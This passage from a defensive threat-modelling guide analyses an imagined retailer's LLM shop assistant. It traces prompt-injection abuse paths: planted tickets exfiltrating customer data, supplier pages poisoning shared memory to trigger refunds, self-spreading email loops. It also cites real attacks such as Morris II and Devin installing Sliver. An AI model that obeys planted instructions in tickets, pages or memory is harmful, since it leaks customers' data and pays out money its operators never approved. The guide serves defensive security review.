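The tables should describe the running system, but reviewers often copy them from the design document, which may be out of date. For this retailer, that document might still show the search as a tool for staff and the memory as a list of customers' preferences. A reviewer can check the tables by taking some real prompts from the logs and tracing every passage in them to a row. If a passage has no row, the inventory is missing a source. If a vendor will not reveal what its component stores, the reviewer should write "unknown" rather than leave a gap.

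### Boundaries when all text meets in one prompt

On an ordinary data-flow diagram, a trust boundary runs between two components. It cannot run through a prompt, because the developer's rules and an outsider's ticket form one sequence of tokens there. The code that assembles the prompt is the last place where software can still identify the source of each passage. The diagram should therefore show this code as a separate process, with one arrow for each source and a trust boundary across every arrow that carries outsiders' text.

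Agent systems have further boundaries after that point. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) marks seven, including those between planning and execution, between the agent and its tools, and between memory and future sessions. It notes that a single attack may cross several in sequence. *Agents of Chaos* adds the boundary between the registry that offers add-ons and the developer who installs them, which product diagrams rarely include.

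Each arrow then gets a label naming the least trusted person who could have written what it carries. A short scale is enough: developers, staff, identified outsiders such as suppliers, and anyone else. The finished prompt takes the lowest label of anything in it, and everything the model produces from that prompt takes the same label. This applies even to an answer that drew only on a staff article, because nobody can yet reliably tell which parts of a prompt influenced an output.

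Searching the output for copied words can miss an attacker's influence. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) distinguishes explicit spread, where fragments of the attacker's text appear in the output, from implicit spread, where the text controls a decision without appearing in it. In path C, the supplier's page caused the refund call, but the call contains an order number and an amount, and none of the supplier's words.

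Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give a more exact version that also covers secrecy. Each piece of data *x* has a set *W(x)* of people who could have written to it and a set *R(x)* of people who may read it. If the model produces *y* from inputs *x₁* to *xₙ*, then

$$W(y)=W(x_1)\cup\dots\cup W(x_n),\qquad R(y)=R(x_1)\cap\dots\cap R(x_n)$$

Anyone who could have written any of the inputs is a possible writer of the output, but only people who may read every input may read the output. Suppose a customer called Ana asks an assistant about her kettle, and the search returns a public help article and an old ticket from another customer, Ben. Ana and staff may read her message, everyone may read the article, and Ben and staff may read the ticket. The possible writers of the answer are Ana, Ben and staff, but only staff may read it. If the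 assistant sends the answer to Ana, it could reveal information from Ben's ticket.

This calculation shows that Ben can influence what Ana sees, and that Ana may see what Ben wrote in confidence. The retailer wanted the assistant to learn from old tickets, so it may remove personal details from them and let everyone read the result. Security engineers call this kind of deliberate release declassification. Endorsement is the decision to treat particular untrusted data as trusted for a stated purpose. The diagram should show each exception and who approved it.

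### Carrying labels through storage and between agents

Labels are easiest to lose when the system saves something. A summary of a supplier's page looks like the assistant's own work, so a reviewer may label it that way. The summary should keep the supplier's label when the system stores it in memory and when it retrieves it. Schneider describes the danger as a summary from one user's session on Tuesday becoming context for another user on Friday.

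Data the system saves can cause harm even if it contains no harmful instruction. In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) describe a user who asks an agent on Monday to note the details of an invoice and on Tuesday to pay it. If an attacker wrote the account number on the invoice, the agent can do what the user asked and still pay the attacker. Their design stores a label with every saved result and restores the label when a later request uses that result.

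The same rule applies to messages between agents. Schneider considers another agent only as trustworthy as the worst input it receives. In one of his examples, a customer-service system has a triage agent that talks to customers and a transaction agent that moves money. The triage agent passes on messages, so a customer's text can reach the transaction agent looking like a request from the triage agent. If the retailer splits the shop assistant in this way, the arrow between the two agents should carry the label "anyone".

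Under strict labelling, every output from the shop assistant gets the lowest label, because every session starts with a message from a stranger. The labels then no longer distinguish anything. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this label explosion, and *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) likewise finds that the label on an agent's context quickly becomes too restrictive. Girrens and Wang measured the effect of strict enforcement on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks with attacks. Enforcement cut the success rate of one strong attack to zero, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 53% to 29%, mainly because the agent often has to act on outside information to complete legitimate tasks.

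A diagram blocks nothing, so it avoids that drawback, but its labels still need to be informative. It helps to label individual fields and record what kind of value each can hold. Costa and colleagues point out that a yes-or-no answer taken from untrusted text carries only one bit. An attacker can make that answer wrong but cannot fit an instruction into it. An arrow marked "anyone, yes or no" is therefore much less worrying than one marked "anyone, free text". Deciding which code should enforce the labels is part of choosing controls.

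### Which components must be trusted

The trusted computing base is the set of components that must work correctly for a security rule to hold. A smaller base is easier to check. Researchers disagree about whether it should include the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun, in *The Attack Surface of Agentic AI*, include the model's weights and the system prompt, along with the code that isolates tools, the storage for passwords and keys, and the indexing pipeline and stores for the company's own documents. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* leaves the model out and treats it as a possible attacker. Its base is the operating system, the sandbox, the policy, the code that checks each action against the policy, and any labels.

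To decide whether the model is in the base for a particular system, a reviewer can take one harm at a time and assume that the model does whatever an attacker wants. If the harm still cannot happen, the model is outside the base for that harm. The shop assistant cannot pay a single refund of £500, whatever the model does, because ordinary code enforces the £200 limit. The other refund rules, such as the time limit for returns, exist only in the system prompt, so both the model and the system prompt are in the base for an undue refund of £150. A persuasive customer can get such a refund without altering either.

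Dehghantanha and Homayoun's list therefore describes many current systems accurately, but it should not reassure anyone. They call the model an "untrusted code generator" and tell operators to assume that it may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. The disagreement comes partly from two meanings of trust. An attacker who could swap the model file or edit the system prompt would do great damage, so the retailer must protect both from tampering, but that protection does not help an intact model resist injection. For a few harms, such as wrong advice in a chat reply, no code can check the output in general, so the model stays in the base whatever the retailer does. If the test puts a model in the base for any other harm, the reviewer has found a weakness and should mark it on the diagram.

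The document stores need a similar distinction. The code that indexes tickets and records who wrote them must be in the base, because the labels depend on it. The tickets should stay outside, even though they are the company's own documents in Dehghantanha and Homayoun's sense.

### Who might attack

Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe five classes of adversary, and the reviewer can check each source in the inventory against them.

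- The user types to the assistant directly, as in path A.
- The content author writes something that the assistant will read, and may never use it. The ticket writer in path B and the kettle supplier in path C belong here.
- The supplier, in the security sense, provides a component such as a model, a code library or a tool, and the attacker has tampered with it.
- The insider can change prompts, settings or documents. Dehghantanha and Homayoun mostly consider honest mistakes, such as a developer giving a service account too much access.
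- The compromised service is an outside system that an attacker has taken over. If it hosts the retailer's document index, it can return any passages it likes, and a label saying "staff" on a help article no longer means anything.

The list shows that the shop assistant is most exposed through its memory. Customers and kettle suppliers can both reach the memory through text the model has read, and its contents reappear in everyone's sessions. Path D involves no adversary, so the reviewer should also ask what could go wrong by accident with each source.

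For a public website, labelling schemes from research need to be changed to treat the user's message as untrusted. Costa and colleagues trust it by default, and Girrens and Wang exclude attacks by the user. Either assumption would remove path A from the diagram.

### Two quick tests for how much review is needed

Once the inventory is done, two tests quickly show whether a system needs a full joint review. One is Willison's check for what he calls the lethal trifecta: private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. It is good at catching combinations that nobody designed, since users connect tools from different makers and each tool may contribute one part. A single tool can also contribute all three. Willison found that GitHub's own connector could read public issues filed by anyone, read private code and publish changes.

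The trifecta covers only data theft. Suppose the retailer builds a second agent that reads suppliers' pages and updates prices on its website. This agent sees no private data and cannot send any out, so it passes the test. But instructions in a supplier's page could still make it set the price of every kettle to £1.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the test to cases like this. Under this rule, an agent should have at most two of three properties within a session: processing untrustworthy inputs (A), access to sensitive systems or private data (B), and the ability to change state or communicate externally (C). If it needs all three, its actions require a person's approval or another reliable check. The pricing agent has all three if the reviewer counts the price list as a sensitive system.

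That proviso has already caused confusion. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed the rule but objected that Meta's diagram labelled the combination of A and C "safe", because an agent that acts on untrusted text may do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers every system that matters, and that an agent without B might run in a sealed sandbox. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk".

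A weakness more relevant to the shop assistant is that the rule applies to one session at a time, and Meta describes a new session as one with a fresh context window. Suppose the retailer splits the assistant in two to satisfy the rule. One agent reads suppliers' pages and saves product notes but has no access to orders, so it has A and C. The other works only for staff, reads the notes, looks up orders and pays refunds, so it appears to have only B and C. Both agents pass, but path C still works because the supplier's text reaches the second agent through the notes. The rule catches this only if the notes keep the supplier's label, which gives the second agent property A as well.

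Both tests can also miss path D. A reviewer who takes untrusted content to mean text planted by an attacker will pass a help bot that answers only from staff-written articles, even though the bot can quote a staff-only article to a customer. Meta acknowledges that its rule is no substitute for limiting permissions, and that a user may approve a warning without reading it.

Failing either test is a good reason to do the full review. Passing both is less conclusive, so the reviewer should still check the list of harms and the labels on anything the system stores. The shop assistant fails both tests in an ordinary chat because a stranger writes to it and it can read orders, send email and pay refunds.

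## Tracing abuse paths from entry point to harm

The shop assistant's diagram shows everywhere an outsider's text can go. Most of these routes are harmless, and the retailer wants many of them. For example, a customer's ticket enters the index, and the assistant later uses it to give someone else a better answer. The reviewer now has to find the abuse paths, which are the routes that end in one of the listed harms. A systematic way to find them is to turn the diagram into a graph and search it.

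### From diagram to graph

In a directed graph, one-way arrows connect points called nodes. Here a node is either a place that can hold text or data, such as the document index or the prompt, or an action, such as a refund. An arrow from one node to another means that an attacker who controls the first may be able to influence the second. Dehghantanha and Homayoun label each arrow with the attacker's technique and what must be true for it to work. In one of their examples, a web page leads to a malicious tool command through indirect injection, and the command leads to a changed system file through tool execution.

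An arrow on the data-flow diagram shows only that data moves, such as requests from the model to the refund tool. The matching link in the graph records the claim that a customer can exploit this flow to get an undue refund if the model complies with the request and the tool doesn't check the refund rules.

The preconditions need careful wording because the rest of the review depends on them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun's table of typical preconditions includes "weak schema" and "over-broad tokens". These suit a survey of the field, but a reviewer can't check them. "The email tool accepts any address" is better because a reviewer can test it by trying an address. Where the precondition is that the model follows planted instructions, the reviewer should assume for now that this can happen.

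Some links in an abuse path require two conditions at once, which a simple chain of arrows doesn't show. For example, the model can email out customer data only if the attacker's instructions and the data are in the same prompt. The reviewer can list the presence of the data as a precondition and trace separately how it gets there. The shop assistant easily meets this precondition, because either the customer in the session has already asked about an order or the model looks one up.

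### Searching from both ends

The reviewer starts from a harm and works backwards. Suppose the harm is that one customer's data reaches someone else. According to the inventory, data can leave through the email tool, the page reader or the chat reply. All three get their content from the model, so the step before each is the prompt. The reviewer then lists what feeds the prompt and keeps tracing back until reaching something an outsider can write. Outsiders can write chat messages, tickets, supplier pages, delivery notes on orders and, if they are software vendors, tool descriptions. Five entry points and three exits make 15 routes. Each route can also pass through memory, which brings the total to 30.

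Working backwards saves effort because many attacks on the system don't harm the retailer by themselves. Dehghantanha and Homayoun separate outcomes, such as data theft and fraud, from enablers, which make other attacks possible, such as a lasting foothold or extra privileges. A poisoned memory is an enabler. It harms the retailer only when the system reads it in a later session and pays a refund, so the refund is the place to start.

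A reviewer who searches backward carelessly will discard path D because no one on it looks like an attacker. Tracing the leaked staff-only article back through the reply, the prompt and the index leads to a member of staff who wrote it in good faith, and the only outsider asked an ordinary question. For disclosure harms, the reviewer should therefore trace the secret as well as the attacker's text, and record a path wherever the secret can reach a reader who is not allowed to see it.

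The forward search starts from each entry point and follows the text wherever it can go. On a complete graph, it would find the same paths as the backward search. It is still worth doing because the first version of a graph is rarely complete, and asking where else a piece of text could end up tends to reveal missing arrows.

Tracing forward from the entry point reveals a loop in the shop assistant that nobody designed. A ticket enters the index, then a customer's prompt, and from there it can influence any tool, including email. The email tool can write to any address, including the retailer's own support address, which turns incoming email into new tickets. A planted ticket could therefore make the assistant file more tickets like it. A search backwards from stolen data could easily miss this, since nothing leaves the company. *The Promptware Kill Chain* describes the same kind of loop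 in Morris II, a worm (a program that spreads by copying itself) that researchers demonstrated in March 2024. It made email assistants put its text into outgoing messages, which infected the recipients' assistants.

### Merging and dropping routes

Thirty routes to a single harm are too many to examine one by one, but most are near-copies. Routes that differ only in how the instructions are worded don't need separate links. *PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) puts the number of possible 50-token sequences at around 10²⁵⁰, and the single link "the model follows instructions in the ticket" covers all of them.

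A reviewer can merge two routes from the point where they put the same kind of text into the same session, because every later precondition is identical. The pages of two kettle suppliers merge immediately. A delivery note merges with the chat, since the note normally appears in the session of the customer who typed it. The merged path should still list both entry points, because a filter on chat messages would not cover the note. If support staff later start using the assistant to look up orders, the note will reach a session with far more authority, and the reviewer will have to separate the two routes again. The email and chat-reply exits should stay separate, because a list of allowed recipients would block the email exit but have no effect on chat replies.

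The reviewer should drop a route only if ordinary code makes one of its preconditions impossible. The page reader can request pages only from suppliers' sites, so data that leaves through it can reach only a supplier. That rules out four of the five routes through the page reader. The reviewer should not drop a route because they expect the model to refuse or think nobody would bother to try it. They should record why they dropped each route, because it may become possible again. If a supplier closes down and its domain expires, anyone can buy the domain and collect the data, as researchers did with an expired domain in the ForcedLeak attack.

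These steps reduce the 15 direct routes to nine. The 15 routes through memory reduce to three, one for each exit, because the later steps are the same whoever wrote the note. The remaining 12 routes are manageable, and one of them is not among paths A to D. In that route, a customer types a stranger's order number, the order lookup fetches the record under the service account, and the assistant shows it to the customer. This requires no injection, and the retailer should add it to its list.

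### Paths A to D, link by link

| Link | Step | Precondition |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | A customer types a persuasive claim into the chat | Anyone can open a chat |
| A2 | The model calls the refund tool | The model gives in, and the tool's code does not check the refund rules |
| B1 | An outsider emails in a ticket containing instructions, and the software indexes it | Indexing accepts tickets from anyone |
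| B2 | The search puts the ticket into another customer's prompt | The customer's question resembles the ticket, and the search ignores who may read it |
| B3 | The model looks up customer data | The model follows the ticket, and the lookup accepts any order number |
| B4 | The model emails the data to the outsider | The email tool accepts any address |
| C1 | A supplier puts instructions on its page, and the assistant reads the page | A customer's question leads the assistant there |
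| C2 | The model saves a note based on the page | The memory tool accepts notes from sessions that have read outside pages |
| C3 | The software loads the note into a later session | All sessions share one memory |
| C4 | The model calls the refund tool | The model follows the note, and the tool does not check that the order's owner asked |
| D1 | The software indexes a staff-only article (no attacker is involved) | One index holds both staff-only and public articles |
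| D2 | The search puts the article into a customer's prompt | The article is among the best matches, and the search ignores who may read it |
| D3 | The assistant quotes the article to the customer | Nothing checks the reply against the customer's permissions |

Writing the links out shows where paths share a weakness. B2 and D2 both depend on a search that returns the same results regardless of who is asking, although only one of the paths involves an attacker. A2 and C4 both end at the refund tool, but their preconditions differ, so a check of the refund rules that closes A2 may leave C4 open.

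In Path C, the refund goes to the card used for the order, so a supplier who plants a note makes money only if it has placed orders of its own. It might still want to hurt a retailer that has dropped its products. A reviewer who can't think of anyone who would benefit should keep the path and note this beside it, since the retailer loses the money either way.

### Loops through stored text

Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe their threat graph as acyclic, meaning that no route returns to a node it has left. This is true of a graph that covers a single request, but stored text creates a cycle, because the prompt feeds the memory and the memory feeds the prompt. A program that lists every route through such a graph may never finish, while a person is more likely to lose track of which session the text has reached. Path C goes through the prompt twice, the second time with a different customer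 and different orders in view.

The remedy is to draw one copy of the graph for each session, with the prompt labelled prompt 1, prompt 2 and so on. An arrow out of a store now leads to the next copy, so memory 1 feeds prompt 2. All other arrows stay unchanged within each copy. No route can therefore return to an earlier session.

Each session contains a smaller loop, in which the model calls a tool, reads the result and runs again. A tool result normally stays in the prompt once it arrives, so one node can usually represent the whole growing prompt. If the order of steps matters, for instance because a check runs only on the opening message, the reviewer can also copy the node for each step.

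A few copies are enough, because text can move from one session to a later one only through a store that the model can write to, and no route needs to use the same store twice. With *k* such stores, *k* + 1 copies cover every route. The shop assistant has two such stores, the memory and, because of the loop through the support address, the document index, so three copies are enough. This count assumes that each store is either clean or tainted. An attacker who plants several fragments that work only in combination might need more sessions.

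These crossings have different preconditions. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues) distinguishes persistence that depends on retrieval from persistence that does not. A planted ticket is retrieved only when someone asks a question that resembles it. Text in a memory that the software loads every time is present whatever the user asks, and on the shop assistant one such note reaches every customer.

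The stored text may also just point to instructions kept elsewhere. In October 2024 a researcher planted an instruction in ChatGPT's memory to keep fetching new commands from posts on the code-sharing site GitHub, which the attacker could update at any time. The equivalent in path C is a note to consult the supplier's page before handling a return. The note looks sensible, and someone who inspects it when the assistant saves it will find nothing wrong, because the supplier can change the page at any time and has not yet added the text that later causes the refund. The graph should therefore have an arrow from the supplier's page into every copy of the prompt.

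### Five reference paths and a distance

A reviewer can start from the five reference paths, numbered P1 to P5, that Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe. They believe these paths capture most observed attacks, although they give no count.

| Reference path | What happens | On the shop assistant |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | A user's prompt leads straight to tool misuse | Path A |
| P2 | Outside content reaches the model, which misuses a tool | The first session of path C |
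| P3 | One tool prepares the ground for another | The order lookup supplies data to the email tool in path B |
| P4 | A poisoned index affects a later answer | The beginning of path B |
| P5 | One agent passes malicious text to another | None, as there is only one agent |

The five reference paths fit only loosely. Path B needs pieces of several, and path D matches none because all five begin with an attacker. Memory is also hard to place, since Dehghantanha and Homayoun list attacks on it under P3 and P5, but neither describes a stored note that takes effect in someone else's session. The five are useful starting points for a forward search, but a reviewer who checked only those would miss some abuse paths.

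Dehghantanha and Homayoun also propose a single number for the whole graph, which they call Privilege-Escalation Distance (PED):

$$\mathrm{PED}=\min_{u\in U,\ \pi\in\Pi}\mathrm{dist}(u,\pi)$$

Here *U* is the set of untrusted inputs, *Π* is the set of privileged actions, and dist(*u*, *π*) is the number of links on the shortest route from *u* to *π*. The formula takes the smallest of these distances across the system. They write that a higher PED indicates more barriers to escalation.

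In the shop assistant, path A takes two links, from the chat to the prompt and from the prompt to the refund, so the PED is 2. Closing path B completely, or making it much easier to exploit, would not change the PED. Fixing path A wouldn't raise it either, because the email tool and the order lookup are also two links from the chat. Any system that lets strangers talk directly to a model with privileged tools will score 2, however well it limits what those tools accept.

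A separate distance for each harm would show the longer paths again, but the number of links is still a poor measure of safety. If the retailer puts a triage agent in front of the refund agent and it only forwards what customers write, the distance rises to 3 although nothing new checks the request. A strict check in the refund tool's own code, however, could make the system safer without changing the distance.

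Dehghantanha and Homayoun allow links to have weights other than 1. Weights that reflected how hard each link is to pass would make PED more meaningful, but the reviewer would first have to estimate them, which is part of ranking the paths. When every link has a weight of 1, PED works best as a warning. If the distance for a given harm drops from four to two after an update, a shorter path has opened, and the reviewer should find out where.

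### The promptware kill chain

Network defenders have long divided intrusions into stages, called a kill chain, to look for places to interrupt them. In January 2026, Brodt and colleagues proposed a similar seven-stage chain for what they call promptware, or prompts that behave like malicious software once a model reads them.

| Stage | Meaning | On the shop assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's text enters the prompt | The search selects the planted ticket |
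| Privilege escalation | The model does something it was trained or told to refuse | It ignores the rule against sharing order data |
| Reconnaissance | The text makes the model find out what it can reach | It works out which tools it has |
| Persistence | The text outlasts the session | It saves a note in memory |
| Command and control | The model fetches new instructions from the attacker | The note sends it back to the supplier's page |
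| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other users, agents or systems | It emails a copy of the ticket to support |
| Actions on objective | The harm happens | It pays a refund or leaks data |

"Privilege escalation" here means getting the shop assistant to send an email it would otherwise not send, even though it had permission to send email all along. In STRIDE, elevation of privilege means gaining rights, so a reviewer who uses both schemes should say which sense applies.

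Brodt and colleagues stress that attackers skip and combine stages, and they offer the chain as an aid to thinking. It helps most when a reviewer takes a path already on the list and asks what a missing stage would add. Path A, for example, has no persistence stage. If the persuasive customer could also get the assistant to save a note that kettle refunds need no proof, every later customer would benefit. This is path C with a different entry point, and a reviewer could easily overlook it after classifying path A as a chat threat.

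The chain also roughly shows how attacks have developed. Brodt and colleagues examined 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. In their table, 22 crossed four or more stages: none of the three from 2023, seven of the twelve from 2024, and 15 of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026. The abstract gives the total as "at least twenty-one", and the figure of 15 in the introduction matches only the count for 2025 and January 2026. No attack crossed more than five stages.

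The trend is probably real, since assistants have gained memory and tools over the same years, but it is smaller than the numbers suggest. Many of the 36 are researchers' demonstrations, and a simple injection that made news in 2023 would hardly be worth publishing now. Four stages is also an easy threshold to meet, because all but three of the attacks have initial access, privilege escalation and a harmful action, and so need only one more stage. That stage is most often persistence. Brodt and colleagues count EchoLeak as persistent because the malicious email stayed in the mailbox until Copilot retrieved it.

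The number of stages in an attack doesn't show how much money it will cost. In November 2024, someone talked Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet, into transferring $47,000. Brodt and colleagues record three stages for this attack, which was essentially path A with more money at stake.

### Where ordinary intrusion joins the graph

Some attacks start with a prompt but continue without the model. Researchers used text on a web page to make the coding agent Devin run a program that installed Sliver, an ordinary tool for controlling other people's computers. A similar attack worked on Claude's computer-use feature. From that point the intruder could issue commands directly, bypassing any safeguard on the prompt. Brodt and colleagues point out that running code this way can start a second, conventional kill chain against the rest of the network. The shop assistant has no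 tool that runs code, so an attack on it cannot currently continue this way. The reviewer should record such a tool as a precondition for this path, because a developer may one day add one to analyse sales figures.

An abuse path can also start with an ordinary intrusion. An attacker who steals a staff member's password can write a help article, and it will enter the index with the label "staff". Someone who breaks into a supplier's website can follow path C without being a supplier. The foothold can also be something other than text. Dehghantanha and Homayoun's table includes attacks that persist in an access token or the software update channel, and deleting every suspicious ticket and note would not remove them.

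The graph therefore needs nodes for the staff accounts, the service account's key and the web servers that the assistant reads from. The reviewer only needs to draw each node, show what an attacker could reach by compromising it, and ask the network team how well they protect it. The reviewer doesn't have to work out how someone would steal each password.

### Checking the list against public catalogues

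After finishing the searches, the reviewer can check public catalogues of attacks for anything they forgot. The best known is the *Top 10 for LLM Applications* from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, which released the current edition in August 2026 (OWASP, 2026). The table follows the order and numbering in Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), which quotes the document at length. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, produced in partnership with OWASP, lists the entries in the same order.

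| 2026 entry | Paths it touches | What else it suggests for the shop assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt injection | A, B, C | Instructions in a photo of a broken kettle, if customers can send pictures |
| 2. Sensitive information disclosure | B, D | The stranger's order number |
| 3. Excessive agency | A, B, C | |
| 4. Supply chain | None | A vendor changes a tool description |
| 5. Data and model poisoning | B, C | False statements in tickets |
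| 6. Unbounded consumption | None | A visitor runs up the bill for the model |
| 7. Misinformation | None | The assistant misstates the returns policy |
| 8. Hidden context exposure | None | A customer extracts the refund rules and uses them in path A |
| 9. Vector and embedding weaknesses | B, D | |
| 10. Improper output handling | None | The reply loads an image that carries data out |

The entries that match no path are the most useful. Unbounded consumption shows that the retailer's list of harms omitted cost. Misinformation can cause the harm of path A without an attacker, if the assistant misreads the refund rules and pays when it shouldn't. For each of these entries, the reviewer should either add a path or write down why none exists.

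Path B falls under five entries, and under a sixth if the data leaves through an image instead of an email. A team that files one finding per entry would open five tickets for one problem, perhaps with five owners, who might each close their own ticket and leave the path open. Excessive agency also covers three paths that need different fixes. It works better to tag individual links in a path with the entries that apply. B1 is prompt injection and data poisoning, B2 is a vector weakness, and B4 is excessive agency and disclosure.

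The tags should include the year, because the numbering changed between editions. LLM06 meant excessive agency in the 2025 edition and means unbounded consumption in the 2026 edition. Dehghantanha and Homayoun's mapping uses the old numbers. According to DeepStrike's *OWASP LLM Top 10 Vulnerabilities*, OWASP's main page for the list still showed the 2025 entries in November 2026.

The ranking is of little use for judging any particular system. Three-quarters of the weight comes from a vote among practitioners and one-quarter, for the first time, from records of real incidents. Steve Wilson, the project's co-chair, told ReversingLabs that his team collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and that 6,639 had enough detail to classify. On incidents alone, prompt injection would have missed the top ten. OWASP's explanation, quoted in Infosecurity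 Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, is that teams work hard to prevent it, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database. That is plausible, but the incident count can't confirm it. Vulnerability databases mostly record faults in products, so an incident in which a customer talks a shop's chatbot into a refund may never appear in one. Misinformation, by contrast, ranked near the bottom of the vote and near the top of the incident record.

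The LLM list treats the model as a component of an application. In December 2025, OWASP (2025) published a companion list, the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, which treats the model as an actor with tools and memory. Its entries include goal hijacking, tool misuse, privilege abuse and memory poisoning, according to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*. Path C involves all four. The shop assistant both answers questions and acts, so its reviewer needs both lists.

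MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, is more detailed and better suited to individual links. In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's mapping, path B has codes for indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001), retrieval poisoning (AML.T0070), tool misuse and data exfiltration. The catalogues are hard to combine because each classifies attacks differently. Damianakis and Psounis found that OWASP's lists, ATLAS and the taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST share little beyond the distinction between direct and indirect injection.

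Path D is the hardest to find in ATLAS because ATLAS catalogues attackers' techniques, and this path is a leak without an attacker. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recognise the problem and list weak access control as a precondition for attacks on retrieval. However, their table of ATLAS codes has a row for poisoning the index but none for a search that returns a document to someone not authorised to read it.

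## Ranking the paths by harm and likelihood

The retailer can't close every abuse path at once, so the reviewer has to say which to close first. The order depends on how much harm each path would do and how likely someone is to complete it. The inventory already gives a fair idea of the harm. Likelihood is harder to estimate, because an attack has to succeed at every step on the path and the attacker can usually try again.

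### The chance that one attempt succeeds

For a path with links *L₁* to *Lₙ*, the chance of success is

$$P(\text{path})=P(L_1)\times P(L_2\mid L_1)\times\dots\times P(L_n\mid L_1,\dots,L_{n-1})$$

Each factor is the chance that the attack passes a link, given that it has passed all the earlier ones.

Path B can serve as an example, with purely illustrative numbers. An attacker's ticket about broken kettles is already in the index. When a customer asks about a broken kettle, the search has a 0.3 chance of picking the ticket. Once the ticket is in the prompt, the model has a 0.05 chance of following it. If the model follows it, the email has a 0.5 chance of going out. The product is 0.0075, so the attack succeeds in about one in 133 of the sessions it targets.

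Multiplying the rates for each link works only if each rate comes from sessions in which the attack had passed the earlier links, and separate tests rarely meet that condition. Suppose one tester finds that the search picks the ticket in 30% of all sessions. Another pastes the ticket into the prompt of every session and finds that the model follows it in 5%. Multiplying gives 1.5%. But suppose half the sessions are about returns and half about deliveries, and the search picks the ticket in 60% of the returns sessions and none of the delivery sessions. If the model follows the ticket only in returns sessions, and in 10% of those, the true rate is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.1, or 3%. If it follows the ticket only in delivery sessions, the true rate is zero. The testers would report 30% and 5% in both cases, and those two figures alone are consistent with any true rate from zero to 5%.

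The two tests may also use different texts. The search terms that get a ticket retrieved can change how the model reacts to it. This may be why Chang and colleagues' full attack on a team of GPT-4o agents succeeded more often than the version with the instructions already in context. Multiplying the in-context success rate by a retrieval rate can only lower it, so that calculation could not have predicted the result. A reviewer should use the same text throughout and measure each step of the attack only in the runs that reached it.

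### Repeated exposure

A chance of 0.0075 sounds small, but the ticket stays in the index. If 1,000 customers ask about broken kettles and each session is independent of the others, the chance of at least one leak is

$$1-(1-0.0075)^{1000}\approx0.9995$$

It passes 50% after only 93 sessions.

The sessions are not independent, because they all share one ticket. At the other extreme, one wording in 20 might work on this model every time and the rest never. The model would still follow tickets 5% of the time on average, but the outcome would depend almost entirely on which wording the attacker chose.

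| Over 1,000 targeted sessions | Independent sessions | One ticket that always or never works |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one leak | Above 99.9% | 5% |
| Leaks, if there are any | About 7 or 8 | About 150 |
| Average number of leaks | 7.5 | 7.5 |

A real system lies somewhere between the two, since a model may follow a ticket in one session and ignore it in the next. For a given average rate, sharing a ticket can only lower the chance of at least one leak, but when leaks do occur, many occur together.

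The 5% is not very reassuring either, because an attacker can file many tickets for free. If they file 60 with different wordings, each with an independent 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 95%. An attacker who knows which model the retailer uses can also test wordings on it privately and file only the best one.

Repetition affects the other paths differently. In path C, every later session counts as an attempt, whatever the customer asks. In path A, customers each invent their own argument, so the attempts are fairly independent until somebody posts a successful one online. Path D doesn't need repeated attempts, because if the staff-only article is the best match for a common question, the assistant will probably show it to the first customer who asks.

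### Impact against expected loss

The traditional way to rank risks is by expected loss, which is the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its size. In February 2026 Microsoft argued against this for AI systems with very many users. A failure that occurs once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day in a worldwide product, so a low likelihood gives "false comfort" about a severe harm. Microsoft would rank risks by impact and use likelihood to decide how to respond. Frequent failures would then need automated controls, while rare but severe ones may be escalated to a person.

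The one-in-a-million example is weaker than it looks, because thousands of failures a day at that rate imply billions of interactions, and a calculation that includes the number of interactions will show a large expected loss. The mistake is to rank paths by the chance of failure per session when the loss builds up over a year.

A better argument for Microsoft's rule is that nobody knows the likelihoods well. The table compares two of the shop assistant's paths, again with invented figures.

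| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 400 a year | One planted ticket every two years |
| Chance that an attempt works | 10% | 5% |
| Loss when it works | £150 | £300,000 (150 customers at £2,000 each) |
| Expected loss per year | £6,000 | £7,500 |

Path B ranks slightly above path A. If the true chance of a working ticket is 1%, path B's expected loss falls to £1,500, well below path A's. If the chance is 20%, the expected loss is £30,000. A reviewer who has tried a few dozen tickets can hardly tell these cases apart, so the order depends on a guess. Ranking by impact puts path B first in all three cases. The average also does not show that path B would cost nothing in most years and £300,000 in about one year in 40, which a small retailer might not survive. It also excludes the harm to customers whose data leaked, except where the retailer has to pay for it.

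Ranking by impact alone has its own problems, because a reviewer with enough imagination can make almost any path end in disaster, and the rule gives no way to choose between two paths with similar harms. The ranking also depends on what the reviewer counts as one harm, since a single undue refund is trivial but 40 a year are not. A workable compromise is to estimate the most harm each path could realistically do before somebody notices and stops it, group the paths by that estimate, and order them by likelihood within each group. Expected loss remains useful for deciding how much to spend on a control.

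The advice to escalate rare failures to a person also needs qualifying, because it works only if that person can undo the failure. Nobody can recall an email full of customer data, so on path B the person would have to review the email before the assistant sends it.

### Scoring schemes

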